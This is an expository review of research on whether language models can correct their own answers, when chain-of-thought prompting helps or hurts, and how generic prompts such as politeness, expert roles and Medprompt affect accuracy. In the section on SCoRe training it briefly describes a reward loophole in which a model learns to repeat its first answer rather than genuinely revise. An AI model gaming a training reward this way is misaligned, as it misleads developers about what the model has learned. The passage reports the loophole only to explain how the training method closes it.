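Every gain from self-correction becomes a loss when the answer key is removed. The smallest differences are noise, because GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and the HotpotQA set had only 100.

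On a multiple-choice test, the answer key protects right answers and also lets the model work through the remaining options after a wrong one. GPT-3.5 initially scored 75.8% on CommonsenseQA. Two different random guesses among the other four options on each question it missed would correct half its errors on average, raising the score to 87.9%. The actual loop reached 89.7%, so the written reviews may have contributed very little. GPT-4 gained less from the loop than it would have from random guessing.

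Without the answer key, the drop in accuracy varied a lot between models. On GSM8K, Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo, with the best of three review prompts, fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. None of the three prompts raised either model's score on GSM8K or CommonsenseQA.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was right. The review prompt may also have made the models more likely to change their answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of GSM8K questions, but it changed answers more often on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options tend to look relevant.

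### When revision pays

Suppose a model starts with accuracy a. Revision fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)f − ab,

so revision helps only if b is below f(1 − a)/a. The table gives that limit for a model that fixes 30% of its errors.

| Accuracy before revision | Share of right answers it can spoil before it loses |
|---|---|
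| 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |

Most of a strong model's initial answers are right, so a way of reviewing answers that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before review and 178 after. It must have changed at least 13 of the 191 right answers (6.8%) to wrong ones, and more if it corrected any wrong ones. An answer key prevents this loss by ensuring that the model revises only wrong answers.

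### Weak first drafts and uneven budgets

In early studies, revision sometimes benefited from an unclear first prompt as well as from the answer key. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text that included every concept on a list, but only the feedback prompt made this requirement clear. Huang and colleagues found that revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% with the original prompts. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

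"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain majority vote scored 88.2%. Debate did beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but the improvement seems to have come from having several answers to compare.

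Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, examined whether self-correction studies published up to May 2024 tested models realistically and fairly. They call a test unrealistic if the correction process uses information that nobody would have in practice, and unfair if the first answer gets worse prompts, tools or training than the revision. Some comparisons were blatantly unfair. *Self-Refine*, for example, put wrong labels in the examples for certain first drafts. Studies of toxic language often asked for harmless text only when the model revised its answer. A method called RARR searched the web when checking its answers but not when writing them.

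By these standards, a loop that runs a program and revises it is fair, because a model can't easily use the interpreter before it has written a program. A paper claiming that revision beats other methods should also compare it with voting or ranking that uses similar compute, but many papers didn't.

Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model reliably improved its own best answers on general tasks. This does not prove that models can't do so. Most of the negative studies used simple review prompts, and Kamoi and colleagues recommend using stronger prompts and measuring the quality of the feedback directly.

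### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five puzzle-like tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. People without special expertise annotated four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of chains with its best prompting method.

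When models checked each step separately, their accuracy on reasoning chains without mistakes fell, because each extra check was another chance to find fault. A model can catch more errors simply by flagging more steps, but it then also turns more right answers into wrong ones.

To test correction separately from finding mistakes, Tyen and colleagues gave their software the location of the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. The software deleted that step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write up to eight replacements for the step at a higher temperature. It picked one that differed from the original and let the model finish the chain. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

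| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

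Telling the model where its mistake was roughly doubled the number of wrong answers it fixed on most tasks. It also made some right answers wrong, because a chain of reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. At the rates measured on the shuffled objects task, a model that starts with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that starts with 99% would fall to 92.8%. Gains and losses would cancel out at a starting accuracy of about 87%. That figure is rough, because most of the rates at which right answers became wrong are based on only 45 right answers per task.

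PaLM 2 corrected errors by drawing another continuation from just before the faulty step, and the new one was often better. It did not read the step and explain what was wrong, so the fixing was less deliberate than the paper's title suggests. The method also depends on someone supplying the error's location. In simulations, the location had to be right about 60 to 70% of the time before the share of errors fixed exceeded the share of right answers spoiled on most tasks. A small model trained to find mistakes located them correctly between 6% and 38% of the time, depending on the task.

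Models released after 2023 still had difficulty finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) used incorrect solutions to school and competition problems, with the first wrong step marked, and reports in its full title that models failed even when allowed to look at the solution. A stricter review format may not help either. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, told Qwen3-8B when its HotpotQA answers were wrong and made it choose one of five error types. It chose formatting in 96 of 100 first reviews. Its final accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% for free-form reviews, though with 100 questions the difference is just short of statistical significance.

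### Model revision beside human revision

Failure to improve on a second look would be less interesting if people failed too. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave models and people the same two-pass task. On the second pass each saw the question again together with an earlier answer, and could keep or change it. There were three tasks:

- guessing the 1-to-10 rating that went with a film review (908 reviews)
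- picking which of four explanations lay behind a given answer to a maths question (709 questions, from a set called MalAlgoQA)
- answering questions about the order of events (250 questions, from a set called TISER)

The people were crowdworkers without specialist training, and the target was five per item. The table shows each score before and after revision. For film ratings, the score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

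| | Film ratings, error | Maths explanations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

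People improved on all three tasks, but the models got worse at film ratings and changed little on the other two. Two later models did no better on the maths explanations. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Tao and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of revising from that of simply answering again. Over ten runs, they compared revised answers with new ones the models wrote without seeing their first answers. Revision made film ratings significantly worse for all five models. On the maths explanations, four models showed no clear difference and Claude lost 2 points. On questions about the order of events, Claude rose from 53.0% to 54.8%, a gain of four or five questions. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly, but by their own statistics this gain was significant (p = 0.002).

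The test's design handicapped the models in two ways. First, the second prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether the model agreed. When a neutral prompt told the models to revise the film ratings only if they found a specific error, they revised far less and their performance fell less, though it still fell. Second, the required format put the answer before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason unprompted had to choose its revised answer before writing any reasoning about it. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it replies and did no better, so the format can't fully explain the poor results.

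The human and model results are less comparable than the matched design suggests, because people revised their own answers in some trials and other people's answers in others. The published figures for agreement between annotators combine both kinds of trial. If the human scores also combine them, some of the human improvement came from seeing another person's answer.

Tao and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an earlier answer contains no new information about the correct one, so conditioning on it can't reduce the model's uncertainty. I don't think this argument works as stated, since the people who revised their own answers received no new information either. Step-by-step reasoning also raises accuracy without adding outside information. A second pass could in principle do the same, although in this experiment it mostly didn't raise these models' accuracy.

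Their other measurements don't fully fit the claim that models can fix errors but not find them. On the maths explanations, models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they did detect some errors, but many changes replaced one wrong answer with another. When told that an answer was wrong, Mistral-Large and Llama found the right one about 17% of the time, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%. Tyen and colleagues had told models where the error was, which is much more useful than telling them only that there is one.

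### Where a second look helps

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians born in New York. A model may list several people and get some wrong, but it can then check each name separately, which is easier than answering the original question. Puzzles in which a few numbers must combine to make 24 are similar, because the finished expression is easy to evaluate.

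Exam questions offer less of this advantage. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their own reasoning up to ten times, stopping early if a model reported that it was satisfied.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
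| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

MedQA has 1,273 questions, so the gains there are about 13 and 15 questions. They could be real, but the losses on PubMedQA are just as believable. GPT-4o accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time on every test. Letting a model keep its first answer limits both the possible harm and the possible gain from revision.

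### Training models to revise

Prompted models may revise badly because they were never trained to revise well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini models with a method called SCoRe. The model answers a question, receives a general instruction to look for errors, and answers again. During training, the reward depends on the correct answers, but afterwards the model needs no outside feedback.

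An obvious reward for right answers has a loophole: the model can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards right second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

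r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α sets the size of the bonus. Fixing an error earns 1 + α, and keeping a right answer earns 1. Leaving an answer wrong earns nothing, and spoiling a right one costs α.

On MATH, the original model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After SCoRe training, it scored 60.0% on the first answer and 64.4% on the second. Most of the improvement in revision came from spoiling fewer right answers. The original model spoiled right answers on 15.8% of all questions and fixed errors on 4.6%, while the trained model spoiled 1.4% and fixed 5.8%. In the formula, b, the share of right answers spoiled, fell from 30% to 2%, and f, the share of wrong answers fixed, rose from about 10% to 15%.

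Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, train a model by rewarding its written reflections. A program checks the model's first attempt. If that attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training makes the words of the note more likely but does not directly reward the words of the answer. The aim is to teach the model to reflect in general, rather than to train it on one task.

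One of their two tasks was to choose the right software function and fill in its parameters. The other was to build an equation from given numbers, such as making 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23. One solution is (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. The last column below is the share of first-attempt failures that the second attempt fixed.

| Model and task | First and second attempt, before training | First and second attempt, after training | Failures fixed, before → after |
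|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, equations | 6.0%, 10.2% | 34.9%, 45.0% | 4% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, equations | 31.7%, 38.0% | 41.6%, 50.3% | 9% → 15% |
| Qwen2-7B, function calls | 66.4%, 69.4% | 72.2%, 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calls | 64.9%, 70.9% | 68.7%, 74.9% | 17% → 20% |

After training, the models fixed a larger share of their failures, even though the remaining failures were presumably harder. But much of the gain appeared on the first attempt, before the model wrote any reflection. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first-attempt score rose by 29 points. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improved the models' reasoning generally. Ordinary training on the same problems might have helped as much, but the main results don't include that comparison.

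This method also relies on outside feedback. In both training and testing, a program checks the first attempt and determines whether the model retries, so the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. SCoRe answers the objection of Huang and colleagues more directly, because its model has to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

### Checking phrases inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models write "Wait" and "let me check" in the middle of their chains of thought without being asked. The best-known example is in DeepSeek's report on R1. Partway through training, R1-Zero interrupted its solution to an equation with nested square roots, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started to reconsider its steps. DeepSeek presented the passage as a sign that reinforcement learning had led the model to re-evaluate its approach without anyone teaching it to.

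Others doubted that the habit was new. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the pretrained model R1-Zero started from already wrote such phrases. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cite further work that traces reflective behaviour to pretraining and describes reinforcement learning as amplifying it. A pretraining origin seems likely, given how often people change their minds in text on the web. Training could still have made the habit more useful, so knowing its origin isn't enough to determine whether the phrases have any effect.

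One way to test whether models can correct themselves is to make them keep reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning chains. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, their software could remove the end marker and add "Wait". In one example the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the added word it recounted and got three. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, forced continuation raised the score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The software added "Wait" regardless of whether the current answer was right, so the model did correct itself without outside feedback, but a gain this small is weak evidence.

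Zhai and colleagues instead cut short 1,880 chains in which four reasoning models had correctly solved GSM8K or MATH problems. They stopped each chain after its first step, then its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted everything after the earliest step that gave a right answer as redundant.

| Model | Redundant steps, GSM8K | Redundant steps, MATH |
|---|---|---|
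| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% |

For QwQ-32B on MATH, half the chains needed only their first step, but the average was 7.2 steps because a minority needed many more. On the hardest MATH problems, redundancy still ranged from 46% to 85%. When GPT-4o-mini read the shortened chains and supplied the answer, redundancy across both tests fell to between 31% and 60%. Part of the measured redundancy therefore depends on the reasoning model's own ability to reach the answer from very few steps.

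These figures probably overstate the waste. A lucky early answer counts even if the model would have got the problem wrong one step later, and a long chain gives the model many chances to guess right. The model might also have solved some of these problems without written reasoning. A user doesn't know in advance which chains will be right, so a check that proves unnecessary on an easy problem may still have been worth making.

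The reward is a plausible cause of the excess. If training rewards a right answer and doesn't penalize length, a model has no reason to stop as long as more text might help and doesn't hurt. Zhai and colleagues prove a version of this claim and propose subtracting a small amount from the reward for each step. In practice, developers also cap the length of a reply, which limits the incentive to continue.

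In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first stating an answer, using five sets of maths problems. This later text mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it. They then fine-tuned models on reasoning chains with different amounts of this checking. More checking mainly made the models' first answers more accurate and did little to help them correct wrong ones. Stopping the chain soon after a candidate answer appeared cut reasoning tokens by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.9%, so the late checks still caught a few errors.

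## Large tests of generic prompts, 2024 to 2026

A generic prompt is a phrase that a user can add unchanged to almost any question, such as "Review your answer", "Let's think step by step", a polite phrase, or an instruction to act as an expert. Early studies tried these prompts on a few models and datasets. From 2024, several groups tested them on many more datasets or repeated each question up to 100 times. Step-by-step prompting was still much more accurate than forcing the model to answer directly when a problem involved calculation or formal rules, but it helped little on most other tasks. Politeness and expert roles made no consistent difference to average accuracy.

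### Where the published gains came from

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that together made 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average gain was under 1 point. Many of the largest gains outside those three groups came from tasks that involve some calculation or logic, such as a BIG-bench task about following directions that requires counting steps.

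Published results can be a biased sample, but Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while scores on commonsense and reading comprehension hardly changed.

Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning. Chain of thought brought a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with one of these datasets, by a strict standard that allows for the number of comparisons. Twenty-six of those gains were on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, or on its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Another 16 were on StrategyQA and MuSR (a set of puzzles that includes murder mysteries), which are both designed to require several steps.

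To find out what drove the MMLU gain, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the gain. Users can't apply this test in advance because it depends partly on the reply, but a question's subject usually shows well enough whether it needs calculation.

All these figures are gains over a forced direct answer, not over the default reply.

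### Setting up a problem and carrying it out

A word problem has two stages. Suppose Courtney says that 48 people came, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning turns the story into an equation, 1.2x = 48. Execution solves the equation and gets x = 40. Sprague and colleagues tested which stage benefits from a chain of thought by having models write a formal plan, then varying how the plan became an answer:

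| Set-up | Plan | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | The model answers at once |
| Chain of thought | Part of the written reasoning | The model works it out in writing |
| Plan, then direct answer | A program or logical formulas | The model answers at once |
| Plan, then chain of thought | A program or logical formulas | The model works through the plan in writing |
| Plan, then solver | A program or logical formulas | A Python interpreter or a theorem prover computes the answer |

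The tests used GSM8K, a version of it with larger numbers, and two sets of logic problems. For many models and datasets, the models had to write out their working to get most of the gain from a chain of thought. Having a plan and then answering at once was not enough. The main benefit of a chain of thought on these problems therefore comes from carrying out the steps and keeping track of their results.

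In most cases the solver did better still, even though Sprague and colleagues gave no credit for plans it couldn't parse, apart from the credit for a random guess on multiple-choice questions. A model with access to such tools should usually use them for the calculation.

This also helps to explain the weak results of chain of thought on commonsense questions, which involve little calculation. But the comparison with solvers used models from 2024 or earlier. Reasoning models have since become much better at long calculations, so a solver's lead on problems of this size is probably smaller now.

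### Tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they have to put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this research to look for tasks where chain of thought would hurt models. They adapted six classic experiments, and in three of them chain of thought reduced accuracy or slowed learning for most of the models tested.

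The first task used strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules. The model saw 15 strings that followed the rules and had to decide whether a new one did too. Each string that broke the rules differed from a valid one by a single letter. In the second task, the model saw a face and had to pick the same person from five pictures, all of which fitted the same verbal description.

The third task was to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. The model guessed each vehicle's group, was told whether it was right, and went through the list again until it made no mistakes or had done 15 passes. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. The table shows results without and with a chain of thought for the three models that did all three tasks.

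| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Faces, accuracy | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Vehicles, average passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |

The vehicle task shows most clearly that the harm came from the kind of reasoning the models wrote by default. With chain of thought, GPT-4o levelled off at eight right out of ten, exactly the score it would get by relying on the 80% rule. The correct answers were all in its context from the first pass, but it kept looking for a general pattern in its written reasoning. When the prompt firmly told the models to match license plates, chain of thought did as well as direct answers.

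On 440 of the letter-string problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues report this as a drop of 36.3 points, the most striking figure in the study. It is weaker evidence because it compares two different models, as they had no way to turn off o1-preview's reasoning.

On the other three tasks, models didn't consistently follow the human pattern. People who try to explain a contradiction become worse at recognising it as one, but with a chain of thought GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentence pairs, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Chain of thought made no significant difference for any model on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. It mostly helped with choosing the best apartment from a long list of features, probably because a model can reread the list while a person has to remember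 it.

Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with random draws of 50 from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. None of the 100,000 draws had as large an average loss. This overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks, and results from several models on the same task aren't independent. Still, finding three tasks with losses among six is a good success rate for a rule of thumb.

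Studies from 2026 report similar losses from the built-in reasoning of newer models, which a user can often switch on or off. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker intended but hurt on some physics questions and trick wordings where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often on questions about other people's beliefs when they reasoned longer. Harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the reasoning tokens reduced the failures, so some of the extra reasoning probably did harm.

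*SyntaxBench* (October 2026) tested simple operations on characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off than on when the prompt had one example, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered. These studies test a model setting rather than a prompt. As of early October 2026, no large test of generic prompts seems to have covered models released since mid-2026.

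### One prompt, opposite effects

The same instruction can help one model and hurt another on the same questions. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on written descriptions of household scenes. In one group of tasks, the models had to say how a scene would look from another viewpoint. In another, they had to list objects and their relations in JSON, a strict data format that software can read. The table shows how scores in English changed when the models were given a step-by-step prompt instead of a direct-answer prompt.

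| Model | Viewpoint | Scene in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +32.4 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | +23.8 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.2 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −5.6 | −21.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −14.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15.6 | +1.1 |

DeepSeek's viewpoint score rose from 10.2% to 42.7%. Pan and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps let DeepSeek work out references one at a time. They attribute each change to the particular combination of model and prompt, which seems right, since model size and age don't explain the pattern.

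The losses in the last column came from failures to produce valid JSON. With the step-by-step prompt, eleven of the thirteen models produced it less often, and Mistral-7B's rate fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Pan and colleagues think the reasoning used up some of the limited number of tokens available for the JSON. A developer could avoid many of these failures by letting the model reason first and requesting the JSON in a second call, as Kojima and colleagues did with final answers in 2022.

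### Better on average, less consistent

A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania measured the effect of step-by-step prompting on eight models, including three reasoning models. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are hard enough that people with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% right. Each model answered every question 25 times under three conditions:

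- direct: an instruction to give only the answer, without explanation or thinking
- step by step: the instruction "Think step by step"
- default: no instruction about how to answer, and none about format

The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct condition by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain of the five non-reasoning models, at 4.4 points, and that gain was not statistically significant. Step-by-step replies took about 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of 35 to 600%.

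Reasoning models gained little, if anything, from the step-by-step prompt. The changes were +2.9 points for o3-mini, +3.1 for o4-mini and −3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while replies took 20 to 80% longer. Telling these models to answer without thinking probably did little to stop them reasoning before they replied. If so, the direct condition was close to their default, which would explain why the step-by-step prompt added so little.

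The non-reasoning models often wrote out short reasoning in the default condition too. Meincke and colleagues write in the abstract of *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025) that asking for steps had little impact on models that already reasoned this way. The double-digit gains over direct answers therefore don't measure what users would gain by adding the instruction to an ordinary question.

The step-by-step prompt also made several models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions each model got right in all 25 trials. Compared with direct answers, this share rose by 10.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three non-reasoning models, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also fell by 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model.

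Average accuracy can rise while this count falls, because 25 right answers in a row is a very strict standard. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its replies are independent, the chance that all 25 are right is p²⁵. For p = 97%, this is only 47%. Here is an invented test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Prompt | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 trials |
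|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 100% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Step by step | 97% | 60% | 78.5% | 23% |

The step-by-step prompt triples accuracy on the hard questions and lowers it by only 3 points on the easy ones. But the model now occasionally gets easy questions wrong, and it hardly ever gets a hard one right 25 times in a row. A longer reply gives it more chances to make a mistake.

Average performance is the relevant measure for someone who asks each question once. Consistency matters more when software sends a model similar questions thousands of times and each error has serious consequences. In that case, a majority vote can offset most of the loss from the extra variation.

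### Politeness and expert roles

The group's first report, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered the GPQA questions 100 times with each wording, and a question counted as correct if the model got it right in most trials. GPT-4o scored 4.0 points higher with the order, and GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please". Only the second difference was statistically significant, and because the differences went in opposite directions, they give no reason to prefer either wording.

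The same change of wording raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. These differences are far too large to be sampling noise, even after allowing for the 198 questions compared. Meincke and colleagues couldn't explain them, but a plausible reason is that they set the temperature to zero. If two answers are then nearly tied, almost any change of wording can switch the model from one to the other in most trials. Such switches help about as often as they hurt, so they cancel out over a whole test.

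Meincke and colleagues also make a misleading comparison with guessing. They note that the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 trials was not significantly above the 25% expected from guessing. But a person who guessed afresh each time would essentially never get the same question right 100 times. Only someone who repeated their first guess in every trial would score 25% by that standard.

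Results on tone from other groups also disagree. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that models did better on multiple-choice questions when the prompt was rude. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions, ten times in each tone. Average accuracy was 88.7% with polite prompts, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.6% with sycophantic ones. With the very polite prompt, accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 89.8% between runs, so a researcher who ran each tone once could easily have reported a difference of a point or more by chance alone.

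The Wharton group's fourth report tested prompts that give the model an expert persona. According to Penn Today, the university's news service, six models answered graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Lennart Meincke said people had expected personas to help a great deal when language models first came out, but that they matter less today. The result makes sense for exam questions, since a question about quantum states already shows that the answer requires physics.

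### Medprompt and the first reasoning model

Some prompts do much more than add a phrase. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft built Medprompt, a procedure for answering medical exam questions with GPT-4. It has three parts:

1. Software searches a collection of solved questions for those most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt. GPT-4 has written a chain of thought for each, and the researchers discarded any that reached the wrong answer.
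2. The model reasons step by step before it answers.
3. The model answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software takes a majority vote. Shuffling counters any tendency to favour an option because of its position.

Medprompt removed nearly half the errors on the MedQA licensing questions. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Microsoft and OpenAI, compared Medprompt with o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1.

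| Model and prompt | MedQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, question alone | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o, question alone | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90.2% |
| o1-preview, question alone | 96.0% |

With a simple prompt, o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on eight of nine medical tests. The exception was a set of clinical knowledge questions, on which o1-preview scored 93.6% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8%. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain o1-preview's overall lead, because it also scored higher, by 98.2% to 92.7%, on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended.

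This comparison changes the model and the prompt together, so it can't show whether Medprompt's parts had stopped working. Nori and colleagues tested them separately on o1-preview. Majority voting with shuffled options, which uses more computation, still helped on every test. Examples had shown GPT-4 how to reason, but five of them lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, and examples slightly lowered scores on average across all the tests. Pushkin and colleagues found something similar with Mathstral on school maths.

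A longer prompt describing the kind of exam and the required answer helped slightly. It also told the model to think deeply, so the information about the task may not explain the whole gain.

Nori and colleagues also compared telling the model to answer quickly because of an emergency with telling it to take as much time as it needed. The unhurried prompt, which included the line "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong," produced far more reasoning tokens and higher accuracy. But the baseline was again a prompt that discouraged reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the unhurried prompt would improve accuracy over asking the question alone.

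The remaining gains were expensive. GPT-4o with a few examples answered all the MedQA questions with 88% accuracy for about $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with a vote among five answers reached 96% for about $500. In the main comparison, o1-preview also scored 96.0% with a single answer, so the vote added very little on this test, where some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions.

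### Prompts that add information

A generic phrase is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the particular task. It can only change how the model goes about answering, which developers can also change by training. Information about what the user wants is different, because training can't supply a requirement that the user has left out. Huang and colleagues' correction to the first *Self-Refine* prompt, for example, worked by stating such a requirement from the start. The instruction to match license plates did the same in Liu and colleagues' vehicle task.

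Examples can also provide this kind of information. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate texts for politeness and offensiveness. Prompts with examples were best or tied for best for seven of the eight models on each task. Examples reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's error on offensiveness from 28.9% to 5.3%, while a persona prompt gave an error of 48.4%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated politeness better with a persona than with examples.

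These results are compatible with the finding that examples hurt o1-preview. The right answer to a medical question doesn't depend on the examples, so the examples mainly showed the model a way of reasoning that it didn't need. But what counts as offensive depends on the people whose judgments the model has to match, and examples can show what those people consider offensive.

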